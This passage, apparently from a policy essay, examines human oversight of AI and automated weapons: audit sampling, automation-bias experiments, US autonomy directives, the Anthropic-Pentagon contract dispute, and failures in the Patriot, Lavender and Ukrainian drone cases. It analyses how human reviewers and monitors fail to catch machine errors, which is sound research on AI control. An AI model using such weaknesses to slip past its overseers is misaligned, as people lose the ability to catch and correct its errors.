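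Employers also have a financial reason to let reviewers skim. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking every line of a financial draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses the firm ten hours. A full check saves time on average only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts are wrong. At an error rate of 1%, the firm would spend 45 hours checking a hundred drafts to save ten hours. The calculation changes if it includes harm to other people, such as an applicant who loses a job, but the firm doesn't normally pay for that harm.

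### Auditing a sample

Instead of approving every decision, a person can pick some at random and examine them thoroughly. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one wrong decision is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of coming across at least one error, an auditor needs to review 299 cases if the error rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. These sample sizes barely depend on how many decisions the system makes, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. At ten minutes each, 299 cases take about 50 hours to review, whether the system made 30,000 decisions that year or three million.

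A sample of 299 cases is enough only if the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half, she needs 598. A random sample can also miss a problem that affects few people. If a hiring system is unfair to applicants with career breaks, who make up 2% of applicants, a sample of 299 will include about six of them. The auditor would have to sample that group separately, which requires her to suspect the problem first.

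Control over a policy therefore scales, unlike control over each decision. A manager can learn from an audit how the system treats people in general, then change its thresholds, have it retrained or withdraw it. But an audit does little for most of the people the system has already wronged. If 1% of 100,000 decisions are wrong, an audit of 299 cases will find about three of the thousand people affected. When the errors have a common cause, the organisation can search its records for others in the same position. Otherwise the rest have to appeal, and many won't know they have grounds to. The British regulator's draft guidance is therefore right not to accept spot checks.

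### Cadets and civilians

Audits and case-by-case review both depend on someone who can recognise a mistake. An experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point tested this ability in May 2025. The 236 cadets who took part looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail, whether each belonged to their own military or the enemy's. They then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

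*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The public sample came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%.

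Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so they overstate how careful people were. In a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, the chance of following the AI when it was wrong was 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how thoroughly their adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The public responded almost identically to both descriptions. The cadets' response is a small but useful sign of understanding, because someone who adjusts her trust to a system's record is doing more than approving its output.

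Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training caused the gap between the cadets and the public. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but people who choose a military academy may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure.

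The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials counted roughly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

In the larger survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. Over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If training has the same effect, a brief introductory course could lead some reviewers to over-rely on AI.

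### When there is nothing to check

People follow advice much more readily when they can't check it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments framed as drone warfare. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each for about two thirds of a second, with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could reconsider before choosing whether to fire a missile.

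When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and the 423 participants in the second, which ran online, did so in 67.3%. Accuracy fell from 72.1% for first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Whether the robot was physically present or looked human made little difference. People who considered it intelligent were more easily swayed.

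Participants' average confidence in their first answer was only about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, and nobody had told them that the robot was guessing. If they assumed it was competent, they had some reason to defer to it, so changing their minds wasn't obviously careless. Holbrook and colleagues say that they weren't trying to model how armed forces identify targets. The experiments show how readily people in a simulation trust an adviser whose record they don't know, even after a reminder that errors in drone strikes can kill children.

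The West Point participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, while the drone participants had to rely on memory. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a reviewer needs independent evidence as well as the authority to disagree. If an officer sees only the machine's conclusion and a blurred image, her approval adds little. For the same reason, Roff and Moyes had asked for accurate information about the target and its surroundings.

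### Making disagreement expensive

Even when people can check an output, the design of the form they fill in may discourage them from correcting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Some participants only had to flag an error, while others also had to supply the correct figure.

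Participants who had to supply a correction when they disagreed were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Disagreeing took an extra step, and some people avoided the work. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI mattered more than age, sex or other demographic factors. People who expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier found errors more reliably than people who favoured automation.

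Many workplaces have the same imbalance. A caseworker may be able to accept a recommendation with a click but have to write a paragraph to overrule it. The organisation may have good reason to ask for the paragraph, since overruling a correct recommendation also does harm, but only caseworkers who disagree have to do the extra work. Asking for a short reason on a random selection of decisions, whether they accept or overrule the recommendation, would remove the imbalance. Under either arrangement, the caseworker formally has the authority that the European and British rules require.

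### Professionals and a biased adviser

Lawmakers often rely on human oversight to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a test of whether it works, with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers and played a game that involved repaying a loan. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from each of twelve pairs of these people, and earned more if they chose well.

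One group of professionals decided alone. Another received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't make the professionals more careful. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. This is discouraging for the EU AI Act, because a similar warning might satisfy the provider's duty on automation bias.

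However, even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe them as averse to algorithms, not biased towards them. They often overruled good advice in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred. They earned no more than the group without AI, although most would have earned more by consistently following either system. A reviewer who often overrules a machine can still pass on its bias, because a slight influence on each choice adds up over thousands of choices.

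In interviews afterwards, participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

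Earlier research had similar findings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green (the critic of oversight policies) and Yiling Chen, in which participants assessed defendants before trial. In some conditions, seeing an algorithm's risk score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

### Does adding a person improve accuracy?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

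They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), a medium to large gain. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). So if only accuracy mattered, it would have been better on average to leave the whole task to the better of the two.

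The average conceals a large difference between two situations. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better than people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One research team had used the same design for several tasks, which makes the pattern easy to see:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
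| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. The bird-watchers overruled it when it was wrong. The readers of hotel reviews, who did only slightly better than chance on their own, had no good way of knowing which of the AI's answers to reject.

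This is a problem for anyone who wants people to check very capable AI. As a system improves, it needs correcting less often, and the reviewer becomes less able to tell when it does. AI has improved a lot since mid-2023, so the hotel-review situation is probably more common now than in these experiments.

The result doesn't settle whether a person should keep supervising the machine, because the experiments mostly measured average performance and gave no special weight to disasters. Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted a human fail-safe to catch mistakes that no attentive soldier would make. A reviewer who makes a few ordinary decisions worse but stops one attack on a school bus may be worth having. Experiments would have to test reviewers on that kind of mistake to find out whether they would stop it.

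### Why people miss the machine's mistakes

Psychologists first studied the problem in aviation. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and made recommendations. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it made two kinds of mistakes, which researchers still distinguish: errors of omission, in which they missed a problem because the computer didn't alert them, and errors of commission, in which they followed its advice even though it was wrong.

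Reliable machines make both kinds of error harder to avoid. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct outputs in a row has good reason to expect the next to be correct, but she still needs to examine it as if it might be wrong, which is hard to keep up for eight hours.

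The arithmetic at the start is therefore flawed, because it had the reviewer catching half of the mistakes however many there were. If better software cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, she will see about one or two mistakes a day instead of 14, and may well catch a smaller share of them. Fewer mistakes would probably still get through, mostly because the software would make fewer.

Operators can also lose their skills, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation." Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to take over when something unusual happens, which is the hardest part of the job. But the operator stayed in practice by doing the routine work. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) applies her argument to AI that looks for hazards. If the system misses an unexpected hazard, a person who has come to trust the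 system is ill-prepared to notice the hazard.

The experiments described so far can't measure how fast skill fades, because most of them took minutes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites related research on learning among people who used language models for knowledge work. Fluent assistance left them feeling that they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

Several of the laws discussed earlier require reviewers to understand a system's output, but experiments give little support to the idea that explanations help people supervise AI. Across the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, showing people an explanation made no significant difference to how well they did with the AI. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds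 of practice and an explanation of how it worked.

An explanation can even make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, because a machine that gives reasons seems more competent. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises. For example, a caseworker can check "the applicant's income on page 3 is below the limit" by turning to page 3, but "income contributed 40% to the score" gives her nothing to look up.

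### What has helped

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance, according to the same summary. The reviewer then has her own opinion to compare with the machine's, which helps if she has good grounds for it. But all the participants in the West Point and drone experiments gave a first answer before receiving advice, and most of the drone participants still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Those who kept their answers had been more confident at first, at about 66 out of 100 compared with 49 for those who changed them.

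It also eliminates most of the expected time savings, since the reviewer has to do the whole task herself. An organisation could require it for serious cases and a random share of the others. That would keep reviewers in practice and let the organisation regularly compare their judgement with the machine's.

The evidence on training is promising but weak. The cadets were ten percentage points less likely than the public to follow wrong advice, but it is unclear how much of that difference came from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, and notes that their first experiences with it strongly shape how they use it later. A training course could therefore show new reviewers the system's typical mistakes before they have seen it succeed many times.

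Sending people fewer and better-chosen cases may help most, although the figures so far come from a simulation. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) models reviews of payments in the main American food assistance programme. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, that 80% of its flags are real errors, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they see. Under these assumptions, four of every five cases a reviewer opens contain a real error, so she has little chance to become complacent.

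The same rates can be applied to the system that makes 144,000 decisions a day, assuming for simplicity that the AI can detect every kind of error. At an error rate of 1%, the system makes 1,440 mistakes a day. A hundred reviewers who read every decision and catch half the mistakes would correct 720. If the AI flags cases for review instead, it produces 1,440 flags, of which 1,152 are real mistakes, and reviewers correct about 922 of them. One person could review the day's flags at 20 seconds each, and ten people could spend more than three minutes on each.

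But under this arrangement nobody reviews the 288 mistakes the AI didn't flag, and there may be some kinds of error it can't detect. In the simulation, reviewing only flagged cases allowed 17 jurisdictions to meet the target for payment errors if reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors they saw, and 21 if they corrected all of them. Adding ordinary review, which also covers unflagged cases, raised those numbers to 24 and 27. Adding ordinary review therefore helped more than having reviewers correct every error in the flagged cases. A random audit of unflagged cases could also reveal what the AI misses, at lower cost.

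Assigning separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance might also help. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which the researchers did this. The average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most participants in these experiments had little at stake. The professionals in the European study earned about five euros, and nobody lost a job or a loan because of their choices. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no evidence of it tested experts on tasks from their own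 field.

This suggests that experiments on the public exaggerate how badly trained staff would do. But expertise doesn't make people immune. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The European professionals, too, were choosing in roles close to their own jobs.

In another respect, laboratory tasks may make people look better than they are. Researchers have to include many machine errors to collect enough data in a few minutes. The robot's opinions in the drone experiments were random, and the West Point advice was wrong about as often as it was right. A system that an agency would buy is wrong far less often, and Lyell and Coiera found that people are most likely to miss errors when a system is highly reliable. The West Point experiment couldn't detect errors of omission, because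 participants had no chance to revise their answers in rounds without advice.

Most of the experiments also leave out institutions. In a workplace, colleagues can discuss a strange result, a customer can complain, and a manager can set a quota that leaves no time to discuss results or deal with complaints. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's standing procedures might instruct soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Testing individual soldiers for automation bias wouldn't reveal that problem.

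Walter (2023) argues that people should supervise AI only in uses where their supervision has been shown to prevent harm. An employer could collect this evidence by adding cases with known errors to reviewers' ordinary work, without identifying them, and counting how many errors the reviewers catch. The cases would have to be fictitious or already closed, so that missed errors harmed no real applicants. The result would reflect the reviewers' actual training, workload and quotas.

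## Military rules and what happened in use

Armed forces have supervised automated weapons for decades, in conditions no laboratory can reproduce. The United States has had a written policy on such weapons since 2012 and began changing the rules around it in 2026.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), rewritten in January 2023, requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers how engineers build a weapon and how the services train people to use it. It doesn't require a person to judge each attack, which Article 36 had demanded in 2013, or set a fixed level of judgement. In 2018 the US government told the CCW that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, battlefields and even functions of the same weapon.

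A commander might send loitering munitions over a valley to find radars. Under the directive, a munition must finish its attacks within the time and area she intends, or else break off or ask for further input. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The commander must use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war. If these requirements are met, she may let the munition choose which radars to attack. The directive doesn't specify how much she must know about the valley at the time of the attack.

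The directive sets more engineering requirements than the CCW text of September 2026. Weapons must function as anticipated, and the people responsible for them must be able to audit and explain the technology. States cut references to similar qualities from the CCW text.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. Whether a system needs this review depends on who selects the target and what the system is for:

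| System | How the directive treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a tank the operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | Autonomous, but defensive and aimed at objects | No |
| Loitering munition that looks for any radar in an area | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Separate database that proposes people as targets | Probably not a weapon system | The directive doesn't apply |

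The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in "cases of urgent military need". The last row of the table shows the largest gap, because software that only proposes targets is not a weapon but can still determine who dies.

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the rewrite added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the review, but no major new limits. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* warned that the directive could make such weapons easier to develop. Both may be right, since a clear review procedure also makes it clear how to get a weapon approved. There is little evidence of how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon was known to have gone through it.

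### What changed in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, signed a six-page AI strategy for his department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement.

The memo's text doesn't support this. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) doesn't mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgement over force, but leaving a directive out doesn't repeal it. In June, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV still described the standard as current policy.

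Human Rights Watch had grounds for concern. The memo directs the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It sets up a monthly board that can waive "non-statutory requirements", and Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not statute. Under the directive, however, only the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, so it is unclear whether the board could do so. The memo also orders officials to align existing AI guidance with the new strategy, and it has a classified annex.

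On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The clause on the update calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A weapon can do that while leaving very little judgement to the officer who launches it, so whether the old standard survives depends on how the Pentagon words the update.

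The armed forces had already revised their doctrine on choosing targets, and approved the new version in April without publishing it, according to the Bloomberg report. The new version describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions. It foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. It also states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

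These passages come from a chapter about the future and don't authorise any weapon. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It also says that AI-enhanced decisions need "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't provide them.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This describes current practice, so it is compatible with a doctrine about the future. It is harder to reconcile with the directive, which allows supervised defensive weapons to select and engage incoming threats without an operator's approval. The statement is true only if those weapons don't count as AI, or if shooting down a missile isn't a critical decision. The official also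 didn't say how much the human in the loop knows, which was Roff and Moyes's objection to the button-presser.

The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that on 30 September Hegseth ordered preparations for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. The next day, the Army issued instructions to field autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems faster.

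### Anthropic's two refusals

Hegseth's January memo also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The department was already pressing Anthropic to accept such a term.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts of the dispute, most of them uncontested. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude.

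In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

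At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

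Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. According to Human Rights Watch, OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" in that deal.

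### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. Rita Lin, the judge in the Workday case, heard the California case. On 26 March she temporarily blocked both the designation and Trump's order.

On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process beforehand. She also found that the designation broke the statute and was arbitrary. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin stressed that the department could still choose another supplier.

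The separate case in Washington had the opposite outcome. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it sufficient, without proof of malice, that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates that changed it.

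On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling threatens every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second designation still exposes contractors to legal risk if they use Claude in federal work.

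### Who should set the limits?

Lin's judgment concerned speech, procedure and one procurement statute, and the Washington judges deferred to Hegseth under a different procurement statute. Neither court had to decide whether a company should be able to use a contract to rule out autonomous killing.

The argument for letting the supplier set limits is that Anthropic, having trained and tested Claude, had evidence about the model's failures that a commander lacked. A crane's manufacturer states the maximum load for much the same reason. But a company can't enforce limits on a use it can't see, and OpenAI's deal shows how quickly a customer can switch suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that the new presidential memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to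 limit government use.

Anthropic's limit was also fairly narrow. The company provided Claude for operations in the war with Iran, according to the Bloomberg report, and its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. It insisted that a person make the final decision to use force. An officer who spent a few seconds approving each target Claude proposed might have met this requirement.

The Pentagon answered that no supplier should hold a veto over the armed forces. Voters can remove a president, and a court martial can try an officer, but neither can hold a software company to account for a military decision. This is a good argument against letting a company interfere in particular operations, which Amodei said Anthropic had never tried to do, but a weaker one for letting the department set every limit. According to Huamani, government lawyers told Lin at a hearing in July that AI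 models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware. If so, a commander who uses such a model will struggle to exercise the informed judgement expected under Directive 3000.09.

"Any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does. The American standard of human judgement comes from a directive that the Defense Department can rewrite, and the CCW text isn't binding. Congress could make the standard a statute that applies equally to every supplier and that no official could waive in private. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) recommends including such limits in the defence bill for 2027. However, legislators can't assess each new model, and a rule written for one generation of weapons may not suit the next.

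Congress could set a minimum standard, suppliers could disclose their test results and decline to sell for a given use, and commanders could decide on each attack within those limits. Anthropic and the Pentagon ended up fighting over contract terms largely because Congress has not set that standard.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented failures of supervision involve no machine learning. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Official inquiries examined the shootdowns, which nobody disputes.

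On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. According to the British board of inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that classification were too broad, and the Tornado hadn't answered the battery's identification signal, probably because of a fault. The crew that launched the missile had trained to recognise generic threats but not false alarms.

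On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how operators saw what looked like a ballistic missile and received an order to ready their launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, which nobody had intended.

People were in the loop in the first case and on the loop in the second, so changing their formal position would not by itself have solved the problem. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. It called for more operator involvement and control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, counted eleven Patriot engagements in that war, two of them against friendly aircraft. The other nine were against ballistic missiles,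 which explains why the army didn't switch the automation off.

### Lavender in Gaza

Much less is certain about Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war.

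According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male, and that he added nothing except a "stamp of approval". The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. They also said that for some weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

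If those figures are right, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At the reported error rate, about 3,700 of those names were on the list by mistake. Checking whether someone is male would catch hardly any of those mistakes, because most men in Gaza are not militants.

The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and its information systems as "merely tools for analysts". It said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful and meets the army's own rules.

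Both sides therefore agree that some such system existed, but they dispute what it did, how accurate it was and how carefully people checked its output. Six accounts that agree on the main points are serious evidence, but they come from anonymous sources, and no outsider has been able to compare them with the army's logs. Calling Lavender a tool doesn't settle whether officers handed the decision over to it. To find that out, an investigator would need to know how long officers spent on each target, what evidence they saw on screen and how many proposals they rejected.

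### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both sides towards autonomy. Pilots steer small attack drones by video link, which jamming often cuts in the last seconds of flight. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a vehicle on the screen and the drone follows it to impact by itself. The use of such drones is well established. Because a person chooses the target, these drones would count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09.

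Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That is a strong incentive to use it. The figures don't measure whether those targets were lawful.

Reports of drones that choose their own targets are much harder to confirm. In 2023 the Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* that the drone had carried out a small number of attacks without human control. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said a Russian drone, the V2U, had a similar ability. Neither source is independent, since the company sells the drone and Ukraine is at war with Russia. The claims also don't establish how often drones have killed people whom no human had selected as targets.

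An observer would find it hard to tell which mode an aircraft is in, because the same aircraft may be able to fly in either. These systems use autonomy to keep working when the link fails, but a person on the loop needs that link to call off an attack. The operator therefore has to exercise any judgement before the link fails.

### The school in Minab

In 2026, during the war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to the Bloomberg report. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The Pentagon announced an investigation weeks before it approved the new targeting doctrine.

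The US military used AI in the Iran conflict. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reports the military's assurance that humans make the final decisions. But the use of AI in a campaign doesn't show that it played a part in any particular strike, and Bloomberg's report doesn't attribute the strike on the school to AI. The claim that AI chose the school remains unproven. Settling it would require knowing who or what first proposed the target, which records described the building, and what the people who approved the strike had checked.

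Blaming AI too quickly could also lead to the wrong remedy. Several targeting experts hope more automation would prevent some errors, for example by comparing a proposed target with public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. An alert that a building on the target list appears on a public map as a school would be easy to check, but it would help only if someone had the time and authority to stop the strike.

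### Control spread over many people

Most of the debate about these cases focuses on the last person to act before the weapon fires. Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher who studied how armed forces select targets, argued in articles from 2018 and 2019 that this focus reflects a misunderstanding of military practice. Commanders set objectives, analysts study possible targets, lawyers review them, and planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. A commander then approves the strike, and a crew carries it out.

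Ekelhof's example is an F-16 pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto a target that others have planned. The pilot can't see the target building or independently confirm what it is. Requiring the pilot to personally control the attack would rule out an ordinary practice that predates AI. In her view, control is spread over the whole process, and people who want to regulate autonomy should ask where in that process software takes over human work.

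Her argument explains why proposals about buttons and screens often focus on the wrong part of the process. A program that affects which names reach the analyst may matter more than one that guides the bomb. Her argument also fits Directive 3000.09, which relies on design, testing and training for much of its control.

A process can involve many decisions without anyone deciding on the strike itself. Suppose an analyst lists a warehouse as an arms depot because of an old photograph. The lawyer assesses an attack on an arms depot, and the planner picks a bomb that suits one. The commander approves the warehouse along with eighty other targets, and the pilot receives its coordinates. Everyone has done their job competently, but families moved into the warehouse last week, and nobody was assigned to check what was inside it today.

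Spreading control helps most when the checks are independent. If four people each independently catch half of all mistakes, about 6% get past all four (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). If all four rely on the same database entry, they may miss the same mistakes, and up to 50% get through. Software that feeds one assessment to every stage would push the figure towards 50%, even if just as many people signed off. Working faster has the same effect, because people with less time are more likely to accept what the previous stage passed on. Under the April doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it.

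Ekelhof is right that no single person can carry out all these checks. But someone can be responsible for confirming, shortly before each strike, that the earlier assumptions still hold, and can have the information and authority to cancel the strike if they don't. This could satisfy the tracing condition even when cloud blocks the pilot's view.

### What remains secret

Governments control nearly all the evidence about whether their supervision works. The latest American targeting doctrine available to the public dates from 2018, although the armed forces have revised it at least twice since. Human Rights Watch reports that when campaigners asked in 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the senior review, an official would not comment on individual systems. A 2024 law requires annual reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which gives some legislators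 more information than the public has.

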